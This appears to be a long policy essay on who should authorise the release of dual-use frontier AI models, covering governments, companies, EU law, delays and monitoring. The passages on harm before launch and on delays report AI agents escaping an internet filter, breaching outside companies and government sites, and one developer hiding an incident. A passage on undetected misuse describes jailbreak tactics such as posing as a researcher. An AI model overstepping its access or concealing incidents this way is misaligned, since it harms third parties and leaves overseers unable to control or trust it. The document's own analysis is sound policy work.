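A release committee could answer all ten questions well and still have no authority from the people its decision puts at risk. The company appoints the committee and can overrule it. If the committee is wrong about the flaw-finder, hospital patients, who had no vote in the decision, will suffer much of the harm.

Who should decide whether to deploy dual-use AI is a question of legitimacy, or whether someone has the right to decide for everybody else. Having that right doesn't guarantee a good decision, even from an elected government, and a company can decide well without it.

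### Profits, losses and votes

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $400 million and give customers another $200 million of benefit beyond what they pay. There is a 10 percent chance that someone uses the model in an attack that does $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion. The developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it expects to gain $300 million by releasing the model. For everyone combined, the expected damage is $1 billion and the benefits are $600 million.

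The same gap can make a company too cautious. A patch protects many people who never paid for the model. If the developer expects $50 million in sales and $100 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, it will keep the model private, even if the patches would save hospitals $2 billion.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would correct the first example, but it wouldn't give patients a say. Patients can't each have a veto either, because one refusal among millions would block every release. Democracies usually let elected representatives set the acceptable risk, require officials to give reasons, and allow courts or voters to overturn their decisions. In the AP article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that decisions about AI safety should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye"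 and that this isn't happening.

### What each decider is good at

Those who could make the decision differ in what they know, what they gain or lose, how fast they can act and who can hold them to account.

| Decider | Knowledge | Main incentives | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about the model, less about hospitals or armies | Revenue, reputation, sometimes a mission | Days | Its board and investors, and courts after harm |
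| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer lets it see | Its reputation, and being invited back | Weeks | Whoever pays or licenses it |
| Expert agency | Tests of several companies' models, secret intelligence | Preventing disasters, avoiding blame | Weeks or months | Ministers, legislators, courts |
| Political leaders and their staff | What advisers tell them | Winning elections, national power | Days | Voters and courts |
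| Legislature | Little about any one model, more about what voters accept | Winning elections | Years | Voters |
| Courts | Evidence about harm that has already happened | Applying the law | Years | Higher courts |

None of the possible decision-makers does well on every criterion. The developer knows the most but has the largest financial stake in a launch. A legislature has the best claim to speak for the patients, but several new models will come out while it debates one bill.

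One response is to divide the decision. The legislature decides how much risk is acceptable, an agency tests whether a model exceeds that level, and the developer can still hold back a model that the agency would allow. This arrangement lets several bodies stop a release without giving anyone the power to force one.

Each additional reviewer with a veto catches some dangerous models but also blocks some safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers misses half of all dangerous models and wrongly rejects a tenth of safe ones, independently of the others. Together they would let through 12.5 percent of dangerous models and block 27 percent of safe ones. Reviewers who use the same tests will make many of the same mistakes, so a real system would catch fewer dangerous models and block fewer safe ones.

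### Promises a company can take back

Most restraint on releases so far has come from the companies' own published policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

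Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma is a reasonable argument for the change. But under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The earlier promise also bound Anthropic only until the company rewrote it, and no outsider could have enforced it. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did with the training of its next model in November.

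The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI agreed to in September 2026, has the same weakness. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that they promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

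Trump called these standards "morally binding". In November AP noted that his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. Under the accord, a board can still stop its own company's release. The auditors can report a problem but can't delay a launch.

Amodei welcomed the accord but also wants binding law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, especially if it publishes a model's weights.

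Outside evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi credits both companies for letting evaluators in, but writes that the evaluators haven't received the full access promised, because companies also have trade secrets to protect. AP writes that the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them.

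### The order of June 2, 2026

The US government's main policy on releases is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models the executive order's classified cyber test covers, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't trigger the review, and neither would a cheap open-weight model below the cyber threshold.

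Choosing the NSA has advantages, because its staff know a great deal about software flaws and can compare a model with secret tools. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to exploit a flaw that a hospital would want patched at once. Because the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether this conflict of interest affects the agency's judgement.

Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not released it.

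A 30-day review is long by the industry's standards. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If every release used the full window, a government review would take up about three-fifths of the typical gap.

The order gives no one formal power to stop a release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Mondaq, taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

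### The government stops a release anyway

Ten days after Trump signed that clause, his administration took two of the strongest models in the world, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that a trusted partner told the government it had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar ones.

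The Commerce Department used export controls, the oldest form of dual-use regulation. Its order of June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Export controls do not normally affect domestic customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, probably because a hosted service cannot quickly establish the nationality of all its users.

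On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, which quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

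The US government can stop a release, at least of a hosted model from an American company, and often a request is enough. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

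It is harder to say who made the decision on Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for influence among Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Trump's chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Government testers seem to have examined the model a few days before it went offline, but their results had little effect. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

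The government intervened quickly, and it may have been right to worry about the jailbreak. But a small hospital supplier that lost Fable during a repair had no access to a published test or a hearing. The reported tip also came from Amazon, one of the biggest companies in the industry, so outsiders would have had good reason to want the evidence made public.

### A testing centre without authority

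The testers belonged to CAISI, a small Commerce Department office that the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let the office test models before release. It had completed more than 40 assessments by then. But no company or federal agency has to follow its advice.

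The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June.

Since October, the US AI testing centre has moved closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would transfer to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. AP wrote on November 8 that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre still had no permanent leader. Supporters think the change could bring the centre influence and money, while critics worry that political staff will soften or bury its findings.

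Britain's AISI can't block a release either, but Transformer judges it more influential than America's CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and works closely with the government's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. In the documentation for their summer models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several flaws that AISI had found and none from CAISI. A good tester can therefore improve a model without legal power, provided the developer wants to fix what it finds.

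In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on October 12 that the government wouldn't just wait for companies to say they had done their work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He also pointed to existing product-liability law. These ideas are under discussion, and nobody can use them to stop a release yet.

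Congress may change this. Democrats take control in January 2027, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports, though Trump could still veto their bills. One bill from the outgoing Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the testing centre in law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

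### European and state law

The European Union has the clearest written power to stop a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance or investigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

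A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launch. The Commission has to notice a problem, gather evidence and then act. That may work for a hosted chatbot, but it comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

Several American states have chosen to require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. WXXI News reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

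Transparency laws leave the launch decision with the company. A state official may learn that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons, and may be able to penalise a missing or false report, but does not decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. Amodei says this was intentional. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have targeted the wrong ones. Disclosure was supposed to produce the evidence for stricter laws later, and he now thinks it is time for those laws.

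Disclosure works only if companies report honestly. thezvi complains that Anthropic has one framework written to satisfy California's law and a separate policy that it really follows. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for frontier models eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's outside evaluator couldn't block a deployment, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

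Under the proposed rules, a government agency, or private testers that the government authorises, would test each model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compares this to the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. They would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

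His five principles of November 2026 go further, because they cover what happens inside a company as well as what it releases. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets them out:

1. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or authorised testers would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
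3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. A model that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards. If it didn't, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

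The government can refuse deployment under both the second and fifth principles. Under the second, officials judge the risk of a particular model. Under the fifth, the government sets the standard in advance, so a company can find out before spending billions on training what it will have to show. Rules set in advance leave less room for favouritism, but they go out of date quickly if a model becomes dangerous in a way nobody expected.

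The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day would need a common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested "perplexity", which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, find the geometric mean of those probabilities, and divide 1 by the result:

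perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is attractive for an agreement among rivals because it is easy to compute and reflects general ability. It would be a poor guide to dual-use risk by itself, because fine-tuning a model on software exploits could make it far more dangerous while hardly changing its perplexity on ordinary prose. Companies would also need to test on the same hidden text, split into words or pieces of words in the same way, for their scores to be comparable.

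| Proposal | What a model must pass | Who checks | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An outside evaluation | An evaluator | Not the evaluator |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tests for four kinds of risk | An agency or authorised testers | The government, at release |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | An audit | Licensed auditors | Not the auditors |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessments, tests, a waiting period and safety standards | An agency or authorised testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government, at training, internal use or release |
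| OpenAI, November 2026 | A safeguard requirement at each capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

Constantin points out that OpenAI's post leaves out where the first threshold should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's proposal may still be useful as a basis for negotiation, and its first threshold has a clear purpose, since it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it is much weaker than Amodei's as a way to stop a release.

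Amodei's proposal also has gaps. thezvi supports the testing requirement but asks what would give it "teeth", since the major companies already run tests. Much depends on who defines an unacceptable risk, and a list of principles can't settle that.

### Three objections to a government veto

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, warned about regulatory capture well before the five principles appeared. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) shares Thierer's worry that compliance costs favour established companies. Laws such as the RAISE Act apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them the burden. Frazier wants sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

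A sunset clause is a good answer to rules that outlive their purpose. The argument that this is regulatory capture is weaker than usual in one respect, because Amodei doesn't ask for the protection that an industry normally wants in return for regulation. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm from carelessness even if they follow every rule. A company trying to write its own rules would probably want one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

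More evidence supports the worry about political control. Under the June order, officials can help choose the partners who get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute said this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already in such a conflict when the government suspended Fable, though that doesn't prove the conflict caused the suspension.

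Amodei proposes limiting the government's power to four named risks and adding protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A president who wants to punish a company may find a way around such limits. But the administration took Fable offline without any law written for AI models, so refusing to pass one doesn't keep politicians out of release decisions. A law that required officials to publish their reasons and let a company appeal quickly to a court would at least make favouritism harder to hide.

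The administration's main argument is competition with foreign rivals. Kupor said there was no "magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down. Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down instead of giving up caution. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights better and act against distillation. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

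The strength of this reply depends on how long the precautions take. If Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind, a 90-day wait would use up most of that lead. However, Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a model to improve its successors and wouldn't delay its release to hospitals. Neither Washington nor Brussels can prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. They would need an agreement with Beijing to do that, which Amodei also wants.

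Some critics think a veto is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would spare regulators from judging each model under pressure from companies to approve it. But someone would still have to define "superintelligent", and a model like the flaw-finder can do serious damage while falling well short of any plausible definition.

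### Military use

In the older sense of "dual-use", the decision is whether armed forces may use a model and for what. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The company removed that pledge in February 2025. As with Anthropic's promise to pause, nobody outside the company could prevent the change.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian", and the company's lawsuits were still unresolved in June.

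The Pentagon has a fair argument about legitimacy. Voters choose the president and Congress funds the armed forces, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A general also can't have a supplier deciding in the middle of an operation which targets are acceptable. On this view, a company that sells to the military should accept any lawful use of its product.

A company has the right not to sell something, and it may know that its model is too unreliable for a task. Anthropic's engineers may believe, for example, that the model will misidentify targets, and the government's democratic mandate doesn't make the model more accurate. The law may also be out of date. Amodei argues that existing legal protections rest on the assumption that soldiers are human and may refuse an unlawful order. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to legislation and to oversight by courts and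 senior human commanders. Until legislators write such rules, a "lawful use" standard permits a wide range of uses.

The two sides could agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The supply chain label went further because it also affected what private contractors could buy. A government with this power can punish a company for a safeguard it dislikes, which makes every other company's promise about military use less credible.

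This dispute also affects civilian releases. The government regulates frontier models and is one of their most important potential customers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Toh worries that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

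### What the public could decide

Ordinary people can see at least some of the evidence on car safety. AP reports that the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. A buyer can compare two cars without understanding engineering. AI has no equivalent, partly because the government's testing centre has stopped publishing and partly because good tests don't yet exist for many tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for tasks like booking a flight.

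Elections are an imprecise way to give the public a say. People who voted for Democrats in November may have been thinking about prices, immigration or Trump himself, so the result doesn't show how long they think a company should test a flaw-finding model. People also protest by opposing local data centres, and planning meetings may be among the few places where residents can vote against anything an AI company does. They object mainly to electricity demand, bills and other local effects, but Amodei thinks some of the hostility is an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI.

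The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Consultation can bring up problems that engineers miss, but officials can ignore what they hear. A citizens' assembly would give the public a more informed voice, because its randomly chosen members spend several days hearing evidence and questioning experts before they make recommendations. For the flaw-finder, members could decide whether it is fair to give banks the model three months before hospitals, how much risk to patients would justify a delay, and who should pay for patches. They wouldn't be asked whether a filter works.

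An assembly would be far too slow to review each model when companies release new ones every seven weeks. It could set priorities once a year, and an agency would have to apply them or explain publicly why it hadn't. Choosing which experts the members hear would give the organisers a lot of influence, so an AI company shouldn't run the assembly for its own release, even if it sincerely wants society to decide.

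## Delaying, monitoring and reversing a deployment

Whoever has the right to decide about a model usually makes several decisions. A developer chooses whether to train it, whether staff may use it, what it may connect to during tests, which partners get early access and when to sell it to the public. After launch, the developer may have to decide again because of what users have done. Outsiders can be harmed at several of these stages, including some before launch.

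### Harm before the launch

A rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an OpenAI evaluation.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents involving other companies' models. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a security test, after a misconfiguration let it reach the internet. In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies, one by guessing passwords and two with login details it found in a public repository. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from four American developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems this year.

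In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The incidents support this view. A model inside a lab can be more dangerous than the version customers get, because testers often switch off the filters to see what it can do, and engineers may give it passwords to the company's systems. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model lets it check the company's servers overnight, and one server has a live connection to a hospital. By morning the model may have entered the hospital's network too, even though the developer hasn't released it.

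Rules on internal use could also slow safety research, since researchers have to run a dangerous model to study it. A developer could avoid most of this problem by restricting what the model can access instead of who may study it. A researcher can learn a lot about a model on a computer with no internet connection, though less about how it behaves on a real network.

Companies' own policies on internal deployment are weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on it. Amodei's proposed law would cover this stage.

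### What earlier delays cost

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests because Amodei worried about starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut". The delay gave the public at most a few extra months, because one company's restraint stops working once another launches something similar.

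The delay of Mythos in 2026 was more useful because selected defenders had access to the model in the meantime. Everyone else waited about two months for Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public Mythos-class model. Amodei cites the delay as evidence of Anthropic's good faith, and thezvi, who often criticises the company, accepts that it was costly. But nobody has published a figure for the cost, and partners' later payments would have offset some of the lost sales.

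According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. It also gave no estimate of how much the pause would set it back against competitors, so outsiders can't compare that setback with the one from Anthropic's delays.

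OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) explains that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU adds that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. This decision was about a launch, whereas the pause affected work inside the company, and OpenAI could have done either without the other.

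### Four measures in one announcement

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 describes four separate measures at Anthropic, which some press accounts merge. One is a six-week delay that applies to a model whose pre-training Anthropic had planned to start in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead gives the impression that a finished model will reach the public six weeks late. A different measure concerns public releases. It has no fixed length and depends on Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests and answers.

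| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect model weights and improve alignment | Smaller research projects |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models | Use of models already on sale |
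| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
| Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" to improve later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To slow down AI that builds its own successors | Safety work, once Anthropic approves the model for internal use |

Only the second measure directly keeps a dangerous ability from the public. The third protects outsiders from accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Postponing pre-training doesn't affect existing models, but it gives the company time to protect the next one. Mathur reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and built restricted computing clusters that make weights harder to steal. The company has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A thief may need only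 a few such issues, which is a good reason to improve security before training a stronger model.

Anthropic said no incident had prompted the six-week postponement. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the progress lost in six weeks would have taken about twelve weeks to make in 2025.

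Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, so the real loss may be smaller. If that research makes the eventual training run more efficient, the company recovers some of the time. Investors didn't seem worried. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

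The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. It may add almost no delay if Anthropic would have spent the first two weeks testing a new model anyway. Anthropic could help outsiders check this by publishing how soon it started using its previous models for research.

The hold on general releases is also hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos. Those releases are consistent with the hold, which covers new frontier models, but customers may not notice any difference until they know which launches Anthropic postponed.

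### Can outsiders check a delay?

Outsiders can see that a company hasn't launched a model, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the model was ready, since a company that misses its own deadline can call the delay caution. A postponed training run is even harder to verify. Satellites might detect heat from a data centre, but they couldn't show whether its chips were running experiments, serving customers or training the model the company said it had postponed.

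Evaluators inside the company have a better chance of confirming a delay. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, though thezvi has complained that evaluators haven't yet received everything the companies promised. With access to the records of the computing clusters, an evaluator could confirm that pre-training began in January. To confirm that Anthropic had postponed the run, the evaluator would also need an earlier schedule to compare with the start date. A company could give evaluators its schedule at the start of each year, or publish a hash of it, as Anthropic does with software flaws.

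Some of the four measures are easier to verify than others. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and when the model first worked on improving another model. Limits on internal use should leave records of who ran the model. The hold on releases is the hardest to check because it ends when Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough. Unless the company sets a required score in advance, an evaluator can confirm a test result but can't say whether it justifies a launch.

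Some incidents this year give outsiders good reason to want such checks. According to KTVU, Google disclosed the May attacks in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* relays a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board, and that company officials kept the incident quiet. In another case, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce noticed that their tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently identify the developer, whose own records could probably have settled the question.

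### What a provider can monitor

The provider of a hosted model can look for misuse in a request, the model's answer, the series of actions the model takes and the history of the account. Suppose a user of the flaw-finding model asks how a login routine works, then how to disable a hospital's backups, and then how to word a demand for payment. A filter that judges each request alone might allow the first and even the second, but someone who reads all three will be suspicious.

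Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, told the Harvard Gazette that very few harmful actions would go undetected if a provider used the best available monitors. He also recommends "shadow banning" users who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards, which means restricting them without telling them. This would stop some people with bad intentions from learning how to avoid the monitor. But a nursing student could easily ask three such questions before an exam, and users who don't know they have been restricted can't appeal.

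Records are useful only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that the company's models had broken into three organisations. An alert during the runs would have been better, but without the records the company might never have known about the break-ins.

Providers publish threat reports on some of what they find. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report of September 10, 2026, on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations. Another group of attackers tracked 42 European targets and got into 14 of them. Fraudsters ran more than 4,700 invented personalities on over 20 dating apps.

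Some attackers asked Claude for help writing malicious software and did the rest themselves, while others let it run commands on a victim's network but chose each target. In the most automated cases, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. However, a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation seems to have reduced the human work that attacks required without making the worst ones more serious, at least among the cases Anthropic described.

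Anthropic chose those cases as the most notable and novel, so the report can't show how common each kind of misuse is. The Indian Express couldn't verify the accounts, and some of the governments involved denied them. The report is still good evidence that attackers use hosted models despite monitoring, and that Anthropic sometimes catches them.

### Misuse that nobody detects

A provider's count of misuse leaves out every case it failed to recognise. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, in 2025 and 2026. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security News Wire, includes an extract from her article describing how they had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and work out new tactics. They wanted to know, for example, how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. A provider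 that saw only a question about motorcycle jumps would probably think it came from a motorcycle enthusiast.

Attackers also lie about who they are. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent 134 models more than 200 requests that a terrorist might make. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* reports that claiming to be a security researcher, without proof, made models almost nine times as likely to answer, though they still answered only 16.9 percent of those requests. A lie that gets past the model may also get past a monitor that judges the same conversation.

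In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that the most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked. Casper could reply, perhaps correctly, that these companies hadn't used all the safeguards he recommends. But that would make his confidence in what hosted providers could do a poor guide to what they do now.

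A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by planting test cases. Suppose its red team opens 50 accounts, imitates attackers and gets caught on 30 of them, a detection rate of 60 percent. If the monitors find 90 real attackers in the same period, the estimated total is 90 ÷ 0.6, or 150. This is probably too low, because a real attacker may hide better than the red team or split the work between several providers. But outsiders would learn more from even a rough estimate than from a list of successful detections. It would also help them interpret an increase in reported cases, which could mean either more misuse or better monitoring.

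The developer of an open-weight model has no requests to monitor. Victims, police and researchers may find some misuse, but they often can't tell which model an attacker used. A developer that reports no known misuse of its open model may therefore have no way of knowing whether any occurred.

### Suspending a hosted model

Fable 5 had been on sale for a few days in June 2026 when a reported jailbreak led to the government's export order, and Anthropic switched the model off. The suspension lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic made promises about security and cooperation with the government.

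A customer couldn't tell from those promises whether the original jailbreak still worked. A better way to end a suspension would be to repeat the attack that caused it and publish the result, without details that would help somebody copy the attack.

The episode shows that a company can quickly withdraw a hosted model from everyone, but a full suspension is a blunt measure. A provider can usually start with a narrower restriction, such as closing one account, blocking a type of request or limiting the model to verified users. The provider of the flaw-finding model, for example, might stop it from writing exploits but let it keep suggesting patches. A jailbreak that works on nearly every request is a good reason to suspend the whole service, because attackers can open new accounts faster than the provider can close them.

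### Copies that nobody can call back

A developer that publishes weights has none of these options. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes several tiers of openness, with the developer choosing one after assessing the model's risks.

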